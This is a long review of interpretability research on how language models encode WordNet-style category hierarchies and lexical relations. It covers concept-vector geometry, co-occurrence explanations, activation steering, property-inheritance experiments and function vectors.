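A probe classifies one pair of words at a time, so even a successful probe doesn't show whether a model's vectors for *organism*, *animal*, *bird* and *robin* form a hierarchy. Researchers who study geometry look at how the vectors are arranged, such as which directions meet at right angles and which words lie close together. They have found arrangements that match WordNet, but they disagree about how much of the match comes from the method and how much from simple statistics of word use.

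### Concepts as vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model. By then the model has condensed the text so far into one vector, which they call the context embedding. The model also has a fixed output vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the two, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

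P(token) ∝ exp(context · token)

Adding a vector to the context favours tokens whose vectors point the same way. Park and colleagues define the vector for *animal* as one that, when added, makes animal words more likely but leaves the odds of *dog* against *robin* unchanged. It must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word, and a lower one, which they set to zero, with every other word.

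This ideal cannot represent typicality, since a perfect *bird* vector would not distinguish a robin from a penguin. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to match the ideal only approximately, with some scatter around it.

A toy example with three numbers per vector shows the geometry:

| Output vectors of words | Concept vectors |
|---|---|
| robin (3, 0, 0) | bird (3, 0, 0) |
| dog (0, 3, 0) | mammal (0, 3, 0) |
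| trout (0, 0, 3) | fish (0, 0, 3) |
| table (0, 0, 0) | animal (1, 1, 1) |

The *animal* vector has a dot product of 3 with each of the vectors for *robin*, *dog* and *trout*, and 0 with the vector for *table*. Adding it to the context vector multiplies the odds of each animal word against *table* by e³ ≈ 20 and doesn't change the odds of *robin* against *dog*.

The direction that separates birds from mammals is the difference between their vectors, (3, −3, 0). Its dot product with *animal* is 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, so the two are at right angles. Park and colleagues call this hierarchical orthogonality, and prove that it must hold wherever perfect concept vectors exist. The *bird* vector, (3, 0, 0), is not at right angles to *animal*, because it is the sum of the *animal* vector, (1, 1, 1), and (2, −1, −1). The second part distinguishes birds from other animals, and it is at right angles to *animal*.

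The sibling categories *bird*, *mammal* and *fish* are the corners of a triangle. Park and colleagues prove that if a model can give k categories any mix of probabilities, the categories form a simplex, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. If the three categories lay on one line, the model could not make fish more likely without also changing the odds of bird against mammal.

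### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 numbers per vector. They used every WordNet sense with at least 50 words in that vocabulary, counting all the words below it in the hierarchy, which gave 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. For each concept, they looked for the direction along which its words have high and nearly equal scores.

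Park and colleagues first whitened all the output vectors, rescaling them so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. Whitening doesn't change the model's probabilities if the context vectors change to match. In an earlier paper, they had argued that it puts concepts that vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, at right angles. Without whitening, the hierarchical right angles in Gemma disappear.

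They estimated each concept vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the held-out 30%. On a scale where a perfect member scores 1 and a non-member 0, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, held-out words also scored near 0, so the result depends on which words go together.

They also measured the effect of adding a concept's direction to the context. Moving from *plant* towards *animal* raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.22, so for many pairs the odds changed by a factor of three or more. The calculation used the same words that had defined the vectors. It did not require the model to generate text, because the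 change in log-odds is the same for every context.

The main test measured the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between child and parent, which should be 0.

| Vectors | Parent | Words used for each concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's | true | all | near 0 |
| Gemma's | random concept | all | far from 0 |
| Shuffled | true | all | near 0 |
| Gemma's | true | separate 70% samples | near 0 |
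| Shuffled | true | separate 70% samples | about −0.2 |

The random parents are a weak control because the cosine is −0.71 for any two unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles. A random parent would therefore fail even if the vectors had no meaning.

The shuffled vectors are more informative. They pass the test when the researchers use all the words, because a child's words are also its parent's words, so the averages automatically overlap. Taking separate 70% samples reduces this overlap. In the simplest case, where all the word vectors are at right angles to each other and the parent has twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine changes from 0 to −0.24, close to what Park and colleagues found.

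Gemma's real vectors pass even then, because words of one kind share something that shows up in any large sample of them. The result that survives the controls is therefore that words of a kind cluster together, and the clusters nest as the categories do in WordNet. Results were largely the same for Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the Llama model whose networks merged.

### Nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that we should expect the right angles and simplices from almost any set of vectors. In the toy example, for instance, the right angles don't depend on what the words mean. If we replaced *robin*, *dog* and *trout* with *sofa*, *Tuesday* and *seven* and invented a category for each, the geometry would be the same.

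Golechha and colleagues make the argument with six tokens, the letters a to f, whose vectors are all at right angles. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes", then divide the bleggs into three kinds. The predicted relations hold for these made-up categories if the vectors for a, b and c are averaged. Golechha and colleagues add them instead, which breaks one of the relations. With 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, the vectors can't all be at right angles, but the cosine between two random vectors in that many dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

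They also ran Park and colleagues' code on real and random data. Five categories, each filled with about a hundred unrelated objects, produced right angles and simplices like those of the animal categories. The animal categories also produced them when the output vectors were untrained.

This invalidates the evidence from simplices, since any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line. It weakens the orthogonality result less, because with random vectors the cosine in this test is near zero only if all the words used for the child are also used for the parent. When Park and colleagues tested with separate samples, the cosine was about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for Gemma's.

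Golechha and colleagues also expected words for joy to point in the opposite direction to sadness, but found them at right angles to it. This is correct under Park and colleagues' definition, because a joy word is not a sadness word and should score zero on the sadness direction, as *table* would. But it means that *joy* and *sadness* have the same geometric relation as any other siblings. A model may represent antonymy somewhere, but this method would not find it.

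### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026) show in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that the tendency of related words to appear near each other is enough to make words of the same kind cluster in nested groups.

They counted how often words occur within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. They then compared the count for each pair with what chance would produce:

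M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the single words. M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and at most 2. In word2vec, an older system of the same kind as fastText, the dot product of two word vectors is close to their entry in the matrix M.

The theory needs only one assumption, that M is positive and falls as the distance between the words in WordNet's tree grows. On average it does, and the decline is roughly exponential:

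M ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235 d)

where d is the number of links between the words. By this formula, two directly linked words such as *bird* and *animal* meet about 1.8 times as often as chance, two siblings such as *bird* and *fish* about 1.2 times, and words four links apart hardly more than chance.

Nava and Wyart then work out the principal components of the vectors, which are the independent patterns of variation ranked by strength. Their example is a tree of seven words, in which *organism* divides into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. Putting the distances into the fitted formula gives these components:

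| Component | Strength (eigenvalue) | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | nothing (all seven words have the same sign) |
| 2 | 2.71 | plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | flower from tree, and bird from fish |
| 5 | 1.73 | organism from the four most specific words |
| 6 and 7 | 1.20 and 1.06 | remaining differences between levels |

The components divide the tree from coarse to fine because of its symmetry. *Organism* is equally far from *plant* and *animal*, so a pattern that is positive on one side and negative on the other cancels out at *organism*. The same holds for *animal* and its own two branches, so each branching point has its own patterns. Nava and Wyart prove that, in a regular tree, the main pattern for a large branch is at least as strong as the one for a smaller branch inside it.

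A learner doesn't need a concept of "is a kind of" to produce any of this. But distance is the same in both directions, so nothing in M directly marks *animal* as the hypernym of *bird*. A reader of the vectors would have to infer that from differences between levels, as in component 5.

### How well this carries over to language models

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 regular 15-word trees from WordNet for each starting word and compared the predicted components with the real ones. Their score is 1 if the leading k predicted and real components span the same space, and it averages k/15 for random directions.

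They used word2vec-style vectors computed directly from the Wikipedia counts, and Gemma 2B's output vectors. Both matched the prediction much better than the same vectors shuffled across the whole vocabulary. Both also did better than a stricter control, which kept the same 15 vectors in each tree and changed only which word had which vector. Gemma's result held without whitening, so the objection to whitening doesn't apply to it.

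The match was much weaker inside the models, though the components still matched better than the controls. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single capitalised words such as "Animal" and took activations from each model's middle layer. A single word may be a poor way to elicit what a middle layer represents, and they did not search for a better layer or prompt.

They also repeated Park and colleagues' test on artificial vectors built from the exponential formula alone. The differences between child and parent were again nearly at right angles to the parent, so that pattern doesn't require a mechanism that handles hierarchies. This test is less striking than it sounds, because the formula takes WordNet's distances as its input and so has the tree built in. The real evidence is the earlier finding that counts from Wikipedia follow those distances on average.

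Nava and Wyart kept only the candidate words that had one clear sense, and their theory ignores variation around the average. *Dog* and *leash* are far apart in WordNet's tree, so the formula predicts that they appear together about as often as chance, but they must appear together far more often than that. The theory treats such pairs as noise, although they are central to the question of whether models separate category relations from association.

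### Taxonomy and association are not clean alternatives

A model can learn a taxonomy from association. Nava and Wyart show that associative statistics can produce vectors that separate plants from animals and then birds from fish. This undermines the contrast between taxonomic knowledge and association in Abramski and colleagues' conclusion about Mistral and Llama, which assumes that a model with only associations lacks a taxonomy.

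A hierarchy in the vectors therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate system for category relations. Learning from co-occurrence doesn't show that the model lacks one either, because the source of a model's knowledge doesn't determine how the model organises it. To show that the organisation is associative, a researcher would need evidence that the model can't distinguish the relation between *dog* and *wolf* from the relation between *dog* and *leash*.

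The same statistics suggest that some overlap between the networks is normal. If directly linked words occur together almost twice as often as chance would predict, many of the words that come to mind with *bird* will be its category neighbours. This should hold for people as well as models, since people also hear and read these words together.

Nava and Wyart prove their results for word2vec, and they say that extending the theory to the training of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, remains a challenge. A transformer learns to predict the next token from everything before it, which gives it evidence that counts of nearby words leave out, such as word order. "A robin is a kind of bird" and "a bird is a kind of robin" contain the same words at nearly the same distances, but only the first is common. Co-occurrence is enough to explain a good deal of the geometry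 in Gemma's output vectors, but it may not be the only cause.

### Concepts as sets of attributes

Park and colleagues define a concept by the words that fall under it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) instead builds a geometry on concepts defined by their attributes, so that a bird is something that has feathers, lays eggs and can fly. This approach resembles the 1974 theory that people compare sets of features.

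Each attribute is a direction with a cut-off, and the words on one side of the cut-off have the attribute. A concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. Adding "can hunt" to the attributes of *bird* selects a smaller part of the *bird* region that contains eagles. A hypernym's region contains the regions of its hyponyms, so hypernymy is asymmetric and transitive.

The overlap of two concepts is the region where both sets of attributes hold, and their union is approximately the smallest region that covers both. A lattice is an order in which any two elements have such a lower and upper bound. Xiong proves that any set of attribute directions with cut-offs produces a lattice. Since the proof covers any vectors, evidence about a model has to come from whether its lattice matches real categories, not from the lattice's existence.

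Because real vectors don't divide so neatly, Xiong uses a graded score for how far concept A falls under concept B:

inclusion(A, B) = Σ φ(B's value on m) × σ(A's value on m) / Σ φ(B's value on m)

The sums run over all attributes m. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) increases the more strongly A has the attribute, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes prominent in B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *eagle* has the values 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58 for feathers, flight and hunting, and *bird* has 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33. The score is 0.64 for "an eagle is a bird" and 0.58 for "a bird is an eagle". The true statement scores higher, whereas a cosine would be the same in both directions, but the gap is small. Xiong scales each concept's values to a vector of length 1, so every score falls between 0.27 and 0.73.

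Xiong tested the account on five parts of WordNet (animals, plants, food, events and cognition) and concluded that the models' vectors encode such lattices. A weakness of the test is that WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had GPT-4o propose them and decide which words have which. Agreement with GPT-4o's labels shows that it and the tested models organise attributes in similar ways, but showing that this organisation is human-like would require attribute ratings from people.

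The graded score allows for typicality. A penguin has a low value for flight, so it falls under *bird* less fully than a robin does. Park and colleagues' ideal vectors would not allow this difference.

### Hierarchies inside the model

Park and colleagues' method works only on the output vectors and only for single-token names, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to intermediate layers and multi-token names.

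They give the model a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of" and take the activation for the last token of the child's name, *Tokyo*, at an earlier layer. They then estimate a linear map from there to the activation for the parent, *Japan*, at a later layer:

parent ≈ W × child + b

To find W, they measure how small changes in the child's activation would change the parent's, and average this over many examples. Running the map backwards turns each parent into a direction in the space of the children's activations. The predicted parent of Tokyo is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with Tokyo's activation.

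The researchers tested four models on five hierarchies. To keep the map from succeeding by memorization, they trained it on some branches, such as places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on others, such as places in Asia and Africa. They kept only relations that the model identified correctly in a multiple-choice quiz, so the scores measure how a model represents those relations rather than how many it gets right.

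The steering score in the table below is the share of cases in which an edit changed the model's prediction as intended. For Paris, the edit would subtract the direction for *France* and add the one for *Germany*, and it would succeed if *Germany* became more probable than *France*.

| Hierarchy | Llama 3.1 8B, right parent | Llama 3.1 8B, steering | Qwen3 14B, right parent | Qwen3 14B, steering |
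|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Only some of these are category relations in WordNet's sense. Tokyo is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan, and Lionel Messi is an individual footballer. The organisms come closest, with chains such as dolphin, cetacean and mammal. On that hierarchy, the same model whose association and category networks merged gives the right parent for three quarters of the relations it has learned. In one error, it classed the dolphin as a cetacean but, one level up, as a fish.

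Two controls support the result. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parents within each level, accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02 in all four models, so the method does more than tell general concepts from specific ones. When they edited Llama's activations in random directions of the same size, steering succeeded in 0.14% of cases, against 56% with the real directions. Their method also outperformed a standard linear classifier. Averaged over the five hierarchies, its accuracy was 0.75 and its steering success rate 56%, compared with 0.55 and 35% for the classifier.

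These tests don't include associated words among the alternatives. For *dolphin*, the alternatives are always other groups of organisms, never *ocean*, so a high score doesn't show that the model distinguishes the category from the association. The probing studies of Llama have the same limitation.

Sakata and colleagues also looked for a single "is a kind of" map that would work everywhere. In Llama, one map for all five hierarchies gave the right parent 66% of the time and steered successfully 36% of the time, compared with 75% and 56% for separate maps for each hierarchy and level. A map from one hierarchy often found the right parents in another, but steering with it worked much less well. This fits the 2020 experiment in which a probe on BERT recognised members of categories it had trained on but found no general hypernym relation.

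The separate maps produce similar shapes. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes as clouds of points, without matching the points one to one, and found an average distance of 1.88 between hierarchies and 4.87 between a hierarchy and a baseline. The baselines were random vectors and ordinary text, so a fairer comparison would use sets of concepts that belong to no hierarchy.

In another experiment, Sakata and colleagues edited only a place's direct parent, then tested whether the model's answers about its higher ancestors were consistent with the edit. After they changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, Llama also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. For places where all three levels should have changed, the edit succeeded for 30% of direct parents, 56% of regions and 63% of continents. When the higher levels should have stayed the same, they did so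 85% of the time.

The direct parent changed least often, though it should have changed most often if the change had spread upwards one step at a time. The edit may mostly change which broad region the model assigns, and change the country less reliably. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the edit rewrites a complete tree.

The models also differ in how much these directions control their predictions. In Qwen3 14B, the method found the right parent for 80% of organisms but steered the model's prediction for only 12%, so a direction that identifies an organism's parent may have little influence on which parent the model names.

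## Do models use category relations when they answer?

A direction in a model's activations can identify a word's category yet have little influence on the model's answers, as in Qwen3 14B. Better evidence that a model uses category relations comes from tasks that require them, and from edits to activations that change the model's answer as well as a probe's output.

### Inheriting a made-up property

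Someone who learns that birds are "daxable", a made-up property, can conclude that sparrows are daxable because a sparrow is a bird. Psychologists call this property inheritance. People can infer that Rex the collie has hair in the same way, but using a made-up property ensures they aren't just remembering the answer.

People could also reach the conclusion without a hierarchy, by noticing that sparrows are much like birds in general. In 1998 Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. In a strict hierarchy, robins and penguins would inherit the property equally. Sloman concluded that people may judge similarity instead of consulting a stored taxonomy.

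Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested which of these explanations fits language models. They used 2,016 true pairs of a category and a member, such as *bird* and *robin*, covering 44 categories. For each category they added an equal number of non-members, half of them the most similar to the category and half the least similar. They asked models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

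One measure of similarity used vectors that a language model computed for each WordNet sense, so it reflects how people use the words in text. The other used vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By both measures, some non-members are closer to a category than some members are, but they are different non-members for each measure. By the text measure, a headlight (0.82) is closer to *vehicle* than a sled is (0.70). By the human measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to *bird* than a penguin is (0.82).

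The answers of Gemma 2 9B to questions about two categories show the pattern:

| Second word | Relation to the category | *garden tool* (human measure) | *sea animal* (text measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shovel; whale | member, similar | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| hose; coral | member, less similar | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| spear; aquarium | non-member, similar | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| ham; rack | non-member, dissimilar | 0.01 | 0.05 |

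The numbers are the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Category membership and similarity both affect the score, but members score higher than non-members even when the non-member is more similar to the category. The same held on average for the four models tested; the other three were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models mostly favoured "Yes" for members and "No" for non-members, but Llama on average favoured "Yes" for non-members that people find similar to the category.

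Across all pairs, the models' answers matched category membership 84% to 90% of the time when the non-members were chosen with the text measure, and 79% to 85% when they were chosen with the human measure. The true pairs were the same in both sets, so the whole difference comes from the non-members. Because non-members make up half of each set, the models were wrong about 8 to 14 percentage points more often on those chosen with the human measure.

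The models had more trouble with non-members that resemble the category, as a bee resembles a bird, than with those the text measure produced. The text measure's examples are associated with their categories, since an aquarium goes with sea animals and a headlight is part of a vehicle. We would expect the opposite result from models that had only associations and treated them as category membership, though two examples can't establish what the text measure captures in general.

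The probability of "Yes" also rose with similarity, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 for the text measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the human one. The correlations for the human measure are partly a result of how Rodriguez and colleagues built it. They computed each category's vector by averaging the vectors of its members, which necessarily makes members close to their category.

### Swapping part of an activation

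Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that produces these answers. They started from a simple account of the task, in which a model works out whether B is a kind of A, combines this with the fact that A has the property, and decides whether B has it. If part of the activations encodes whether B is a kind of A, then replacing that part should change the answer.

In one experiment, researchers ran the model on two questions, one about birds and orchids and one about birds and robins. They copied part of the activation from the robin question into the orchid question and checked whether the answer changed from "No" to "Yes". The method, distributed alignment search, learns which part to copy, and that part can be a combination of the activation's numbers rather than individual ones. For example, suppose an activation has just two numbers, and their sum carries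 category membership while their difference carries something else. If the orchid question gives (1, 1) and the robin question gives (4, 2), swapping only the sum turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), because the sum becomes 6 and the difference stays 0.

The score is the share of question pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the simple account's prediction. The swap worked best at the last token of the second noun, starting about a third of the way through the model, and in later layers at the end of the prompt, but it had little effect at the first noun. As a control, the researchers trained the method to make models answer with two irrelevant words, *chart* and *view*, instead of "Yes" and "No". This always worked less well, so the method was finding something specific to the task.

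They next tested whether the part they had found carries category membership or similarity. They took the swaps learned from a balanced mixture of pairs and applied them only to hard cases: members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity. In each cell of the table, the first number uses the human measure of similarity and the second uses the text measure.

| Model | Answers that match category membership | Swap works, all pairs | Swap works, hard pairs |
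|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.85 |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. The drop was even larger when they trained the method only on easy cases, which either taxonomy or similarity could explain. The method then relied on similarity, and for Mistral, with the human measure, the best score fell from 0.91 on new easy cases to 0.68 on hard ones.

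The first two columns suggest a more modest reading of the table, because the swaps succeed almost exactly as often as the models answer correctly in the first place. If a model wrongly treats a bee as a bird, copying its activation for the bee question also copies the mistake. The models probably make most of their mistakes on the hard pairs, so some of the drop must come from those mistakes. The result still shows that the information that decides the answer is graded by similarity, but it is weaker evidence that no purely taxonomic information exists elsewhere in the activations.

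A model's answers should also depend on the direction of category membership. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that birds are. When Rodriguez and colleagues reversed the two nouns, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer from "Yes" to "No" for 49% of the true pairs, Llama for 38%, Mistral for 37% and Gemma 2 2B for 24%. These figures may understate the models' sensitivity to direction, because a person might reasonably guess that a property of robins belongs to birds in general, and a different prompt raised Gemma 2 2B's figure from 24% to 55%.

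This study tests whether models use category relations separately from other knowledge. It found that models use category membership, and that similarity affects how they use it. But similarity is not association, and the two measures gave different results. On the hard pairs, performance fell by 17 or 18 points with the human measure and by only 3 to 5 with the text measure. Sloman's findings suggest that people's use of categories may also be entangled with similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues note that Sloman never tested non-members, such as birds and bats, so we don't know whether people would do better than the models on the hard pairs.

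### What training on images changes

A model could have category knowledge and still fail to use it in a particular task. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) separates having this knowledge from using it by comparing seven text-only models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B, with counterparts trained further on images and text.

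Their test, TaxonomiGQA, uses text alone. A model reads a description of a scene, which might mention a dog on a yellow surfboard, then answers a question such as whether the scene contains any mammals. The researchers made the questions by replacing the object's name with each of its hypernyms in turn. Every question came with four others that named a wrong category, and a model got credit only if it answered all five correctly. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

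The strictest score requires correct answers at every level. For a dog, the levels are *dog*, *canine*, *mammal*, *vertebrate* and *animal*, and a model must give 25 correct answers in a row. On this score and two more lenient ones, the vision-trained model beat its text-only counterpart in nearly every pair, with the exception of Vicuna, an older model. The vision-trained models had probably not memorised the answers, since most did little better than chance when given the questions without the descriptions.

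In three tests, Qin and colleagues found little support for the obvious explanation that seeing images taught the models more about categories. When they asked directly whether a cat is a feline or a vehicle, the two models in most pairs did about equally well, although Llama 3.1 and its vision-trained version differed. They also applied Park and colleagues' geometric method to the output vectors. The similarities between concepts correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between partners, and both partners matched WordNet equally well, at about 0.4. The models' input vectors for hyponyms and hypernyms were no closer together after vision training.

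The difference appeared when the models processed the questions. In the vision-trained version of Qwen 2.5, the similarity between the activations for *dog* in the description and *mammal* in the question better predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Its activations for whole questions also more clearly separated questions that named a true hypernym from those that did not. Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training improved the use of category knowledge but left the knowledge itself largely unchanged.

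The evidence for the negative half of this conclusion comes from the model's first and last vectors and from direct questions, so these tests could have missed changes that vision training made in the layers between. The evidence for the positive half comes from one pair of models, chosen because its gap was the largest, and Qin and colleagues say that their analyses are not causal. Even so, the study shows that two models can give nearly the same answers to "is a cat a feline?" and still differ in a task that depends on that fact. The networks that Abramski and colleagues built from models' answers have the same ambiguity.

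### From words to pictures

In March 2026, *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* tested whether a model can apply category knowledge to a kind of input it has never seen. The researchers connected a language model to an image-processing network trained without any text, froze both, and trained only a small network connecting them. The training questions were about specific objects, such as "Is there a koala in this image?". In the strictest version, this training included no correct use of any of the 53 hypernyms, such as *animal*. The researchers then asked the combined model whether new images contained an animal.

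The model did better than chance, while versions with an untrained language model stayed close to chance. Only the language model could have supplied the link from koalas to animals, so it must have learned that link from text in a form that works outside text.

The researchers then checked whether the model was following a rule such as "if it is a crow, it is a bird". They scrambled the labels, so that *crow* went with pictures of kayaks and *cardinal* with pictures of hummus. A model that followed the rule would say that the kayak picture contains a bird. Performance fell to chance, and a larger, 8-billion-parameter model also failed. When they scrambled labels only within categories, so that *crow* went with pictures of penguins, the model did as well as with the true labels.

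A third arrangement swapped whole categories, for example by giving birds' names to pictures of vegetables. On a smaller set of images, the score was 51.5, compared with 57.5 with the true labels and 34.7 for chance. The difference from the true labels was not statistically significant. So the model can use birds' names for vegetables, provided that all the things given those names look alike.

The researchers take this to mean that the knowledge depends on coherent categories. But the scrambled labels may also have made the task too hard for the connecting network. To label a kayak as a crow, it would have to place kayak images near the model's vector for *crow*, with no visual pattern to help it. It might learn to answer the question about crows without doing so, in which case the language model's rule would never be used. So the failure doesn't show that the language model lacks the rule.

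Neither this study nor TaxonomiGQA uses associated words as wrong answers, and the probing studies don't either. A question that did, such as whether a picture of a koala contains a forest, would be more informative.

### Vectors that carry a relation

All three studies test category membership. Other researchers have looked inside a model for the relation itself, in a form that they could move from one prompt to another. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

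They gave the model lists of examples such as "hot: cold, big: small", followed by a new word. They then spoiled the lists by pairing words at random, which made the model fail. Next, they restored the activity of one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. A few heads did most to bring back the right answer, and the researchers summed the average outputs of the ten most effective:

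v = Σ (average output of head j on antonym lists)

They call v a function vector. When they added it to GPT-J's activation for a single word, with no examples in the prompt, the model gave the word's antonym about 48% of the time. This test used only words whose antonyms GPT-J could give when it had examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2% of the time without the vector and 53% of the time with it.

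Such a vector can't be a fixed step from a word to its antonym, because if big + v = small and small + v = big, then v must be zero. Adding the vector in the last layers had almost no effect, so it seems to determine which operation later layers carry out.

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) represented each relation with the kind of linear map that Sakata and colleagues later applied to hierarchies. For 48% of 47 relations, a single map reproduced GPT-J's answers for most words. By running the map backwards, the researchers could change an answer, for instance making the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar. For the other relations, such as who a company's chief executive is, the model often answered correctly but no single map fitted well. Only six of the 47 relations were linguistic, so the study shows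 mainly that models don't handle all relations in the same way.

### The relation that drives the answer

Function vectors are less abstract than they first seemed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, for seven relations including antonymy, synonymy and category (apple, fruit). They presented each relation in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles, so the vectors reflect both the relation and the form of the prompt.

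The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They found such heads, but in all four models, none of the five best was among the five that most affected the answers.

In one example, the researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with *salty*. By default, the model favoured the French translation and gave *sweet* a probability of 2%. The function vector from English prompts raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points, while the vector from French prompts promoted French antonyms and the vector from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised *sweet* by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But these vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors, and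 they did little when the prompt contained no examples.

So these models, including the Llama 3.1 8B used in the network study, represent a relation in a fairly abstract form, but their answers come mostly from a different representation that depends more on the prompt's format. This helps explain why a prompt's wording matters so much, and it limits what networks built from answers to one prompt can show. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found similarly stable vectors for antonym and category in Llama 3.1 70B, but none for *previous* and *next*, so a model may represent some relations abstractly and not others.

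### Replacing "opposite" with "synonym"

In a 2025 study on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers swapped one category relation for another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features contributed to the answer. Features here are learned components of the activations, as in a sparse autoencoder.

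The researchers found three groups of features that they could change separately. One represented the word *small*, another the language, and a third, in the middle layers, the request for an antonym. The antonym features were largely the same in all three languages. When the researchers suppressed them and put in features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym, the model gave a synonym of *small* in the language of the original prompt. When they instead replaced the features for *small* with those for *hot*, the model gave an antonym of *hot*.

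These results suggest that the model handles the relation separately from the words it applies to. The synonym and antonym features were also not simply opposites, so the model doesn't seem to turn one relation into the other by reversing a sign.

However, the edit began to work only at about four times the features' normal activation, and the researchers used six times. The antonym features also seem to affect the answer by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, which the method can't trace. The researchers therefore know that the features matter, but can't fully explain how.

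Together these experiments show that models have separate mechanisms for at least a few relations and can apply them to many different words. This doesn't mean that models store a network of category links. A model could have a well-defined "find the opposite" operation but poor information about the words it is applied to, which may be why a model gives *table* as the opposite of *chair*. None of the experiments tested words for which the relation has no answer.

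These studies also cover only a few relations, mostly in short prompts with common words. Nearly all of them include antonymy, the easiest relation to tell apart. Opiełka and colleagues included cause and effect (rain, wet), which is closer to a thematic relation, but they didn't test whether a model confuses it with category. The most useful swap would replace a request for a word's category with a request for an associated word. If the same edit changed the model's answer for *dog* from *animal* to *leash*, and its answer for *hammer* from *tool* to *nail*, it would show that the model uses separate mechanisms for category and association, whether or not its networks merge.
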